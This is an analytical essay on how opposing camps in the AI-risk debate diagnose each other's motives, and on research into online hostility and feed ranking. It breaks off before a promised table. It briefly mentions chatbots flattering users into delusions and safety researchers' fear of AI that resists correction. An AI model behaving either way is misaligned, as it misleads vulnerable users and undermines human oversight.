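Psychiatrists took an interest in opposition to nuclear power well before the debate over modern AI. Pahner wrote *A Psychological Perspective of the Nuclear Energy Controversy* (1976) as a psychiatrist on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a research institute in Austria. The idea of a "nuclear phobia" later became associated with Robert DuPont, an American psychiatrist who treated phobias.

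In *Dr. Robert DuPont*, an interview for American public television's Frontline, DuPont recalls that a journalist asked him to watch 13 hours of news reports about nuclear power from the previous 11 years. He noticed that they were mostly about what might have happened or could happen, and concluded that the public had a "what if" fear like the ones he treated. He visited nuclear plants, and spoke and wrote about the subject from about 1980 to 1985. According to The Press' *‘Nuclear fear a phobia’* (1984), the US Energy Department agreed to pay him $85,000 to find out whether such fears could be overcome.

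DuPont thought nuclear power frightened people because an accident could be catastrophic, other people controlled the risk, most people saw no need for the technology, and it was unfamiliar. He said the opposition movement had "a kind of paranoid view" of the people in control. He proposed treating the fear as he treated fear of lifts or flying, by bringing people close to what frightened them. He suggested building nuclear plants in the centres of large cities so residents would see them every day.

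Levi and Holder (1986), in *Nuclear Power*, tested whether opposition to nuclear power came from phobia or from a wider concern for the environment. They surveyed 210 students about the Diablo Canyon plant in California, asking about anxiety, nuclear war, energy and the environment. Students who cared more about the environment were less willing to accept nuclear plants, and those who trusted experts' safety assessments were more willing to do so. Opposition was linked to values and trust, as it is in many ordinary political disputes. But the study was small, and fear may lead people to distrust experts, just as distrust may make them afraid.

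Risk perception researchers, such as the psychologist Paul Slovic, have also argued that it is reasonable to consider more than the expected number of deaths. Three of DuPont's four factors can be good reasons for caution. A society may recover more easily from many small accidents than from one huge one, people may object to a danger they did not agree to, and even a small risk is not worth taking for something nobody needs. Someone who gives these factors great weight may be wrong about nuclear power without having a phobia.

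The fourth factor, unfamiliarity, looks more like a source of error than the others, but DuPont's own examples show that familiarity can also mislead people. He said that nuclear workers became so used to their surroundings that managers had to threaten to fire them before they would follow safety routines, and he described smokers who had lost their fear of cigarettes. If repeated contact reduces fear of both safe and dangerous things, curing someone's fear of a nuclear plant does not show that the plant is safe.

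DuPont argued that the nuclear industry had an outstanding safety record. If that record showed the risk to be negligible, a psychological explanation of the remaining fear would be reasonable. Such an explanation seems reasonable for the people in California he described in NPR's *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power* (2011), who were taking potassium iodide, a drug that protects against radioactive iodine, because of an accident in Japan. But a good record is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, because even a dangerous plant may run for decades without one. The same difficulty affects the debate about AI, where one side fears an event that has never happened and the other cites its absence as reassurance.

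### Explaining an error before finding one

In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for the mistake of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how the error arose, without refuting the argument. He named it after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented, who as a boy overhears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute an argument. Lewis objected that people should show that a claim is false before explaining why someone believes it. If a man thinks he has a large bank balance, we can find out whether this is wishful thinking by checking the sums.

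People who attribute an opponent's belief to bias without first checking whether it is true have usually assumed that it is false. *We're tolerant and they're prejudiced*, a study of supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage in Australia, found that each side considered the other's claims more prejudiced than its own. The researchers conclude that debates over prejudice are partly debates over truth. Disputes about delusion are similar, because whether a fear is irrational depends largely on how great the danger is. Calling the fear a delusion therefore cannot settle a disagreement about the danger.

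Psychological explanations are easy to find for either side's beliefs about AI risk. People who expect catastrophe may be anxious or enjoy feeling important, and people who don't may be complacent or in denial. These explanations can be plausible whatever the real risk is, so they don't help anyone estimate it.

### When motives do matter

Evidence about motives matters most when a claim depends on the speaker's word. Suppose an outside tester with nothing to gain examines a new AI model in private. The tester would call it safe with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.2 if it is not. A listener who starts at even odds should be 82% confident that the model is safe after a favourable report. An employee whose shares depend on the release might call the model safe with probability 0.95 if it is safe and 0.6 if it is not. The same report from the employee should raise the listener's confidence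 only to 61%.

The employee's motive makes the report less informative, but it is still weak evidence of safety. If the company publishes its tests so that others can repeat them, the motive hardly matters, because nobody has to rely on the employee's word.

The employee need not be lying either. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of lawyers who exaggerate their chances of winning when they negotiate with the other side, and must then advise their own client objectively on whether to settle. It links such conflicts to motivated reasoning, so someone who is sincere may still be biased.

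Explaining an opponent's belief by bias, stupidity or illness is legitimate only if there is evidence for it besides the disagreement itself. The participants who read the university president's views on affirmative action had no such evidence when they called her biased. A shareholding, a contract or a history of wrong predictions would count, provided critics look for the same things on their own side. For example, the $85,000 DuPont received from the Energy Department is a reason to check what he said about nuclear safety, but it doesn't refute him, just as his talk of paranoia didn't refute his opponents.

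A person's motives and temperament matter more when judging their forecast of an AI catastrophe than when judging a published argument about one. A forecaster who puts the chance at 20 per cent can give reasons, but choosing 20 over 5 depends on personal judgment that others cannot fully check. If that person had predicted disaster from every earlier technology, the latest warning would be weak evidence, because they would probably have given it whether or not AI was dangerous. Past forecasts can show whether someone has such a habit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters were similarly accurate, which gives neither group much reason to dismiss the other as generally alarmist or complacent.

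## The diagnoses each camp makes of the others

People in the AI debate accuse their opponents of mental illness or a bad temperament, belonging to a cult, serving a hidden ideology, and wanting money or status. Every camp has made and received such accusations. Even a plausible accusation may lack evidence, have no bearing on whether the opponent's belief is true, or fit the accuser just as well.

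### Illness and temperament

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "hysterical fear and paranoia" ran through the public conversation about AI. He called this a moral panic, a social contagion that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who started effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, said in an interview that people should not "neurotically obsess over fictitious stories" of doom. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes the interview in the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

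Verdon has also accused safety campaigners of making other people anxious. In July 2026, nearly 60 people moved to Berkeley for a month to promote AI safety through short videos, according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. When the organizers invited applications, Verdon wrote a post, quoted in Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, calling the project evil and saying it would cause "mass anxiety that is more dangerous than the AI products themselves".

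Clarke finds accelerationism "vaguely psychopathic". Clarke argues that every very powerful technology has caused deaths, so people who promote AI with little thought for the consequences implicitly accept that it will kill some people. But accepting some deaths is not a sign of psychopathy. Supporters of motorways know that drivers will die on them, and Andreessen expects AI to save lives. Clarke would also choose the accelerationists over their opponents, and thinks slowing AI may lead to "more mass graves in the long run". By Clarke's reasoning, people who want to slow AI could seem psychopathic too.

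The Nation (2026) used neuroscience to argue that avoiding introspection would make it harder for Andreessen to imagine other people's lives, because people use the same parts of the brain to understand themselves and others. This is weak evidence about Andreessen, since the findings are about brains in general.

Critics also pathologize enthusiasts for generative AI, whom they call "AI boosters". The technology writer Audrey Watters wrote that debating them is pointless and "like arguing with addicts or cultists". In *The ugly pathologisation of ‘AI boosters’*, Carrigan quotes the remark as the most explicit example of this growing habit. Watters was responding to an essay by Ed Zitron, another critic of the industry, who had defined boosters more narrowly. He compares them to fans of a sports team and excludes people who work with language models every day and don't harass others about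 it. Carrigan agrees with some of Zitron's points but fears that critics will apply the label to anyone who willingly uses a language model.

Watters added that boosters spend their days enjoying their machines' flattery. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* reports that chatbots have led some people into delusions by supporting whatever they thought. But a critic who explains an enthusiast's beliefs this way would need evidence that it had happened to that person, and would still have to answer the person's reasons.

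People who dislike AI face similar remarks. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), the psychologist Michael Inzlicht writes that otherwise smart people "lose their minds" when someone says anything appreciative about AI.

### Cults and religion

Andreessen also argues that concern about AI risk has become a cult. He adapts Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, to AI by adding words in brackets. For example, he gives bans on AI and airstrikes on data centres as the "dramatic events" that believers think necessary. He thinks some people sound extreme because they have worked themselves into a frenzy, not because they know something others don't.

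The definition fits his own essay about as well. He expects AI to transform society, calls its development "a moral obligation", and predicts "a material utopia" if machines take over human labour. World of Weird Things' *marc andreessen’s i have a demand speech* called him the "high priest" of technology and compared his later manifesto to a fire-and-brimstone sermon.

Critics also compare warnings of extinction to religion. The Washington Post quoted some who said that such claims "sound closer to a religion than research", according to *Big bang, low bar*. A page from the Social Science Research Council lists the stages that religious and technological stories of catastrophe share: a prophecy, a period of hardship, and then a moment when humanity's survival is at stake. But one of its examples is an approaching asteroid, and astronomers who had detected a real one would describe the same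 stages, so the resemblance is weak evidence about whether a warning is true.

How a group treats its members, such as whether it punishes doubt or cuts them off from outsiders, would be better evidence of whether it is a cult. Andreessen links to a personal account of time spent at and around MIRI, which is at least the right kind of evidence. If a group did punish doubters, its members' agreement would be less informative, since they might agree under pressure, but this would not refute an argument that outsiders can check for themselves.

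The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complains that Andreessen supports that view only with name-calling. This is slightly unfair, because Andreessen also argues that AI is not alive and so cannot want anything, including to kill people. That argument does not answer safety researchers, who do not assume AI will be alive. They fear a system that pursues a badly chosen goal and resists correction, which a machine might do without any feelings.

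### TESCREAL and other charges of hidden ideology

Torres and Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, coined the term TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideas and movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four concern enhancing humans, creating new kinds of minds, building superhuman intelligence and settling space. Rationalism is a community Yudkowsky founded that tries to improve people's reasoning. Longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

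In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among the people trying to build it. They also say these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. In Truthdig, Torres calls the quarrel between accelerationists and longtermists a "family dispute" because both want humanity or its successors to spread through space. On an imaginary map five feet wide, Torres would put the two groups an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet away.

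Some of this is well supported. Verdon has said that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things", and Andreessen has adopted the label "TESCREAList", as Ethan Zuckerman reports in Prospect. In a critical reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, such as the belief that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about a great deal but both believe in elections and free speech.

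Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the ideas as if they held all of them. An effective altruist may well worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Torres also criticizes longtermists for disturbing thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain deaths of many people. Brennan replies that academic ethics is full of such puzzles, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. Bristow and colleagues note that even critics of the TESCREAL ideas are uncertain how many AI developers hold them.

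If the charge about eugenics is true, it is a good reason to ask whom a company leaves out when it promises to benefit humanity, but it would not show whether people could control a superintelligent system. Shared ideology also does not predict people's policy views very well. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. So Torres and Yudkowsky both want to halt AI despite their opposing philosophies, while Andreessen, who shares many of Yudkowsky's assumptions, wants to speed it up. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is factual, because anyone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years has reason to make it a priority.

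According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres also object in *The TESCREAL Bundle* to building a system whose uses are undefined. Developers can answer that criticism without discussing where anyone's ideas came from.

Accelerationists also make ideological charges. Andreessen described people who want to restrict harmful AI output as "thought police" and "partisan social engineers". In his manifesto, he attributed to people who would slow technology a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering. Critics then found disturbing politics in the manifesto. Vice's *Major tech investor calls architect of fascism a saint in unhinged manifesto* pointed out that its list of "patron saints" includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto of 1919. Because Andreessen chose to include Marinetti, the list is evidence of whom he admires, but it does not affect his argument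 that growth depends on technology.

### What ethics and safety researchers hold against each other

Bristow and colleagues collected the complaints that ethics and safety researchers make about each other, while warning that both groups are more varied than the stereotypes suggest. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and draw faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. They also say that safety research comes mostly from highly educated, affluent white men who overlook harms to other people. The linguist Emily Bender wrote in 2023 that AI is unlikely to harm elites unless it harms everyone else first. Some of the resentment arises because companies have penalized researchers for raising ethical problems, and many of those companies now invest in safety or at least say they care about it.

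Safety researchers complain that ethics researchers dismiss catastrophic risk without sound arguments and resort to insults, such as calling the concern a fetish. They worry that dealing only with present harms would be like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. But safety researchers have also dismissed ethics work. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes titled a 2023 post *"X distracts from Y" as a thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics*. Bristow and colleagues quote someone else, unnamed to protect individuals, who called ethics researchers' concerns politically one-sided "pet issues".

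The objection to unsupported probabilities is an ordinary criticism of an argument, and safety researchers can answer it with evidence. Outsiders can check how varied a field's members are. If the members are too similar, that is a reason to seek other views, but they may still be right. The charge about status applies to the accusers too, because researchers in both fields compete for money, attention and influence.

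The hostility has continued. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast about AI hype, discussed a panel that Bernie Sanders held on existential risk. The episode's description refers to his "descent into doomerism".

Quotations like these cannot show how common the hostility is, because people who insult their opponents in public attract more notice than those who don't. Bristow and colleagues did not survey either field. The satisfaction ratings from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project do measure how people who disagreed about catastrophic risk felt about each other, but they cover only 22 hand-picked participants.

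### Whether laboratories warn of danger to sell their products

Critics in opposing camps accuse AI companies of warning about catastrophe because it is good for business. Ethics researchers say the warnings advertise the power of the technology. Andreessen says some chief executives want regulations that would protect them from smaller rivals. He compares the campaign for AI regulation to the one for Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from illegal sales.

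The accusation combines three claims: that companies gain from the warnings, that they issue them for this reason, and that the public should therefore disbelieve the warnings.

The first claim is plausible. Bristow and colleagues suggest that talk of extinction can bring companies publicity and investment, help them recruit staff, and encourage rules that only large firms can afford to follow. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* doubts that the warnings brought much investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so readers have reason to check the paper's judgments too.

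The second claim is harder to establish. The paper points out that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products, and that warnings may bring regulation that AI companies don't want. It also cites OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged in 2024 that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. If they were right, OpenAI wanted to suppress at least some talk of danger. But a company could advertise a distant danger that makes its technology sound powerful while hiding faults in products it already sells, so the allegation fits either view of its motives.

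A sales motive also cannot explain everyone's warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 largely to criticize such companies freely, and Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before ChatGPT existed. Many academics and members of civil society groups, who had no AI products to sell, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences would be a better test of its motives. If it warns mainly to make sales, its warnings should be strongest when it is seeking investors and weaken when they would cost it money. A sincere company should say the same things in private and sometimes delay a profitable product because of them.

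Even if critics proved that companies warn for profit, the third claim would not follow. A company's warning is little evidence of danger if it would have given the same warning about a safe model, but the danger could still be real. Listeners would have to judge the danger from published tests and the arguments of people outside the company.

Many of the accusers have interests too. Disconnect pointed out that Andreessen's optimism could raise the value of the AI companies in which his firm invests. Andreessen says that anyone paid to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, but the same reasoning would apply to anyone paid to foster enthusiasm. One of his links leads to work by Stanford researchers who, Jacobs notes, had reported AI's benefits as well as its dangers. In a more recent post, which Clarke quotes, Andreessen called the core of the safety movement "a Berkeley lifestyle grift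 fueled by unaccountable dark money". Funding records could support or refute the claim about money. In his 2023 essay, however, Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments should be considered on their merits.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many ethics researchers say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, whatever the speaker's motives. This claim is about effects, so researchers can test it. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

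Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI, or read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

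The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

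| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction was the fall in perceived impact in the second study. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The other six ratings rose, though only one of those increases was clearly more than chance. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

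These results are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of hearing such warnings for years. Critics also worry about regulators and funders, whom the experiments did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that talk of extinction could still affect research funding and official priorities.

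*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers some political evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on present problems such as deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. The paper also reports that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding. But these examples cannot rule out that present harms would have received still more attention if nobody had talked about extinction.

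*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response from someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously, accepted the finding but objected that Hoes had called such risks "sci-fi doom" when announcing it. The response added that Hoes's bias, if any, ran against the result. Such a bias would make the finding somewhat more credible, because the result didn't suit the researcher who reported it.

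### When a view of AI becomes a moral conviction

Some people oppose AI regardless of its risks and benefits. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found that most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would keep opposing it even if it proved beneficial. In an early version of the paper, most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI held their view regardless of the consequences. People's attitudes to the different uses were also closely related, as if they came from one general judgment about AI.

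The team also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, according to a summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). Headlines about AI were about as moralized as those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42 per cent less. The researchers measured some people's convictions up to 573 days before measuring their use of AI, so those people could not have formed the convictions later to justify avoiding it, though they may already have been avoiding AI.

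The summary ends with its own diagnosis of someone who gives several reasons to oppose AI, each of which fails: "You're watching someone feel." The findings do not support such a broad conclusion. If an illustrator objects that companies used her work without consent, AI's benefits do not answer her objection, just as someone who opposes child labour would not change their mind on learning that it was profitable. Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that treating AI as a moral matter could be reasonable, and *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) examines whether it is.

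Supporters of AI can moralize it too, as Andreessen does when he calls its development an obligation and compares blocking it to murder. Researchers could find out how common this is by asking enthusiasts whether they would still want rapid development if AI proved harmful.

Moral conviction makes compromise harder because it changes what a concession means. If the illustrator and an AI company disagree only about a fee, they can agree on a figure in between. If she thinks that training on her work is theft, taking half as many pictures is still theft, and her allies may see any deal as a betrayal. Moral conviction can also make disputes about catastrophic risk hard to settle. A six-month pause means six months of avoidable deaths to someone who believes that delay kills people, while someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone thinks that building it more slowly only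 postpones the disaster.

Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues conclude that changing such attitudes requires addressing people's moral concerns as well as their practical ones. To change the illustrator's mind, a company would have to start by asking permission to use her work, because showing her how useful its model is would not answer her objection.

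## How online forums and feeds amplify contempt

A count of ordinary posts gives some idea of how common contempt is in the dispute over AI, which quoted insults cannot show. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 communities on Reddit, a website where users create discussion groups with their own rules and moderators. The posts date from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to support AI, oppose it or argue about it. The other four, including r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, are large groups for general discussion of AI.

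### Contempt in 25 Reddit communities

Zhang and colleagues called a post toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Criticism of AI or AI companies did not count unless it was insulting. By this standard, 30.0 per cent of posts in the communities devoted to the conflict were toxic, compared with 4.4 per cent in the general ones.

| Communities | Posts analysed | Toxic posts | Whom or what the toxic posts attacked |
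|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% | AI's opponents, in 67.2% of cases |
| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | AI's supporters, in 46.5% of cases |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| General (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies, in 67.5% of cases |

About 24 per cent of all posts in pro-AI communities attacked AI's opponents, and about 14 per cent of all posts in anti-AI communities attacked its supporters. This is weak evidence that AI's supporters are ruder, because a single community, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94 per cent of the pro-AI posts, and toxicity varied so much between communities that the differences between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed groups could easily be chance. The smaller anti-AI communities mostly attacked the technology rather than its supporters. In r/clankers, whose name is a term of abuse for AI systems,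 84.1 per cent of toxic posts did so.

Major events brought more posts but not a higher share of toxic ones. In March 2025, during a controversy over AI pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, posts in the conflict communities rose by 141 per cent. The toxic share stayed between 28.4 and 32.1 per cent from February to April. The number of toxic posts still more than doubled, so regular readers may well have felt that the argument had turned nastier. The toxic share rose from 24.3 per cent in 2023 to 30.3 per cent in 2024 and then levelled off.

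A language model labelled the posts. On 766 posts that people had also labelled, it missed about a fifth of the toxic ones, and about a quarter of the posts it flagged were not toxic. These errors nearly cancelled out in the total, since the model flagged roughly 120 posts and people flagged 112.

The choice of material limits the findings more than these errors do. Zhang and colleagues picked the 21 communities for their stance, so the 30 per cent figure applies to places where people go to argue about AI, not to AI's supporters and opponents in general. They read only the titles and text of posts, not replies or mocking pictures. They also dropped posts marked as removed or deleted, so a strictly moderated community may look calmer than its members are.

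Much of the quarrel is about art. Communities with "art" or "artist" in their names supplied 37 per cent of the posts from the conflict communities, while r/AIDangers supplied 2 per cent. The figures are probably weak evidence of how safety researchers and accelerationists treat each other.

### Who posts

A forum may be hostile because it changes how people behave or because hostile people come to it. Bor and Petersen (2021) tested these explanations in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, using eight studies with 8,434 participants. They found little support for the popular theory that people behave worse in impersonal online discussions because human psychology is suited to talking face to face. Hostile political discussion came mostly from status-seeking people who are interested in politics and equally hostile in person. Bor and Petersen also found initial evidence that online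 discussion feels worse partly because more people can see what these individuals do.

A forum can make a group seem much more hostile by making its rude members more visible, even if nobody becomes ruder. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, five are rude. If everyone talks privately with five others chosen at random, a polite member has about a 23 per cent chance of encountering someone rude. If all 100 read the same forum and the rude members post there, every polite member encounters all five.

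A larger survey, *Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It covered 15,202 people in 30 countries. People who were one standard deviation more hostile than average in face-to-face political discussions were, on average, 0.77 standard deviations more hostile online, and the link was strong in every country. People more willing to take risks for status were also more hostile online.

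Countries differed widely in how much online hostility people reported. Turkish respondents reported the most, and Swedish respondents reported much less than average. Hostility was lower in more democratic countries and in those with more equal incomes. Since many of these countries use the same platforms, ranking systems and like buttons cannot be the whole explanation.

Bor and colleagues were surprised to find no relationship between affective polarization (dislike of the other side) and hostility. Someone who insults "doomers" online may therefore dislike them no more than a quieter colleague does.

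But the survey does not show that platforms leave behaviour unchanged. If everyone were somewhat ruder online than in person, the same people would still be the rudest in both places, and the correlation would be just as strong. The survey also relied on self-reports. The eight earlier studies are better evidence on whether platforms change behaviour because some were experiments.

### What earns approval

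People who already post angrily may learn to do so more often. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They trained a program to recognize moral outrage, which they defined as feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day they tweeted.

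That effect is small, and it was smaller among people who had used Twitter longer. Brady and colleagues argue that it could build up over time or matter more for people with many followers. They could not tell from the tweets alone whether the likes caused the change, so they also ran two experiments on an imitation of Twitter, each with 120 people.

Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Half saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and were rewarded for collecting likes. On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, people in the outraged network favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while those in the calm network favoured the neutral one by 1.7 to 1.

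In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes in both networks, and members of both chose them more often as the rounds went on. In the second, neutral tweets got more likes in the calm network, and its members learned to choose them. People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, depending on what their group rewards.

Participants tried to win likes with tweets that other people had written, so the experiments show how fast people learn a group's preferences but not whether they come to share its anger. Brady and colleagues measured only what people expressed, and they suggest that social media may cause the outrage people express to differ from what they feel.

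The results still help explain how a community keeps its tone. On Twitter, people in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict. Likes affected them less, perhaps because they already knew what their network expected. A newcomer to a pro-AI community where a quarter of the posts attack AI's opponents can likewise learn what is normal there without receiving any likes.

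### What ranking systems select

Large platforms usually rank posts by predicting how each user will react to them. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares the first ten tweets the system selected for each of 806 American users in February 2023 with the ten newest from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets in a random order.

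The table shows how the system's selection differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Participants' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents after reading | −0.17 |
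| Reader's feelings about their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The system chose angrier political tweets than people would have seen from the accounts they followed, and people wanted those tweets less. Attention is evidently a poor guide to what people want to read. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review, likens extreme moral content to fast food. People have good reason to notice wrongdoing, just as their ancestors had good reason to seek out fat, but an exaggerated version can hold their attention against their better judgment. The review proposes this as an explanation, but people's ratings of the tweets would also fit others.

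Milli and colleagues simulated one obvious remedy, showing people what they say they want, by picking the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from a set of about 20. These feeds were less angry and hostile, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. An accelerationist with such a feed might see fewer jokes about accelerationists and just as many about people who fear AI.

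The researchers then tried another version, which ranked tweets without hostility above hostile ones when the participant liked both equally. This greatly reduced attacks on opponents without filling the feed with tweets from the participant's own side. However, the simulation had few tweets to choose from, and half of them came from the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might get a different result.

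The ratings also come from one moment and one sample, which was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall. Over time, a ranking system affects which accounts people follow and what authors write. The newest tweets may therefore have been angrier than they would have been without the ranking system, in which case the comparison understates its influence.

### What readers conclude about the other side

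People who read political tweets tend to overestimate how outraged the writers were. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*. The researchers contacted people within 15 minutes of a tweet about American politics and asked those people how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing it (Northwestern University, *People online might not be as outraged as you think*, 2023). Another 650 people then read the tweets and guessed how the writers had felt. These readers overestimated the outrage but judged happiness more accurately. Those who spent more time on social media to learn about politics overestimated outrage more.

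In later experiments, participants saw invented feeds with either more outraged or more neutral tweets. Those who saw the outraged feed thought Twitter users in general were more outraged, basing this mainly on a few extreme tweets. They also thought the two political groups were more extreme and disliked each other more, and they rated new outraged tweets as more acceptable on the platform. People who think outrage is more acceptable there may post more angrily themselves.

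Carriere (2026) reanalysed the data in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*. Some observations in the first three studies were duplicates, but all the reported effects remained after Carriere corrected the error. This makes a mistake in the calculations unlikely, though a reanalysis cannot show whether new participants would respond the same way.

The tweeters' own reports of their anger may not be a perfect standard. Some may have played down their anger when a researcher asked. Others may have written more angrily than they felt because outrage earns likes, in which case readers understood the tweet correctly and misjudged only the person. Either way, a reader who takes such posts as a sample of what the other side feels will overestimate its hostility.

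The tweets in these studies were about American politics, but people could easily make the same mistake about AI. According to Northwestern University, a small minority of very active, extreme users posts much of the most extreme content. Someone who knew AI's opponents only from the angriest Reddit posts would miss the many people who have doubts about AI but never post about it.

### Whether feeds change how people feel

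The best direct test of whether hostile posts make people dislike their opponents took place on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American election campaign. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

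The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra ones at random positions. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same. Participants rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer, both within the feed and in a survey afterwards. Within the feed, they also rated their own emotions from 0 to 100. The table shows differences from the control group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

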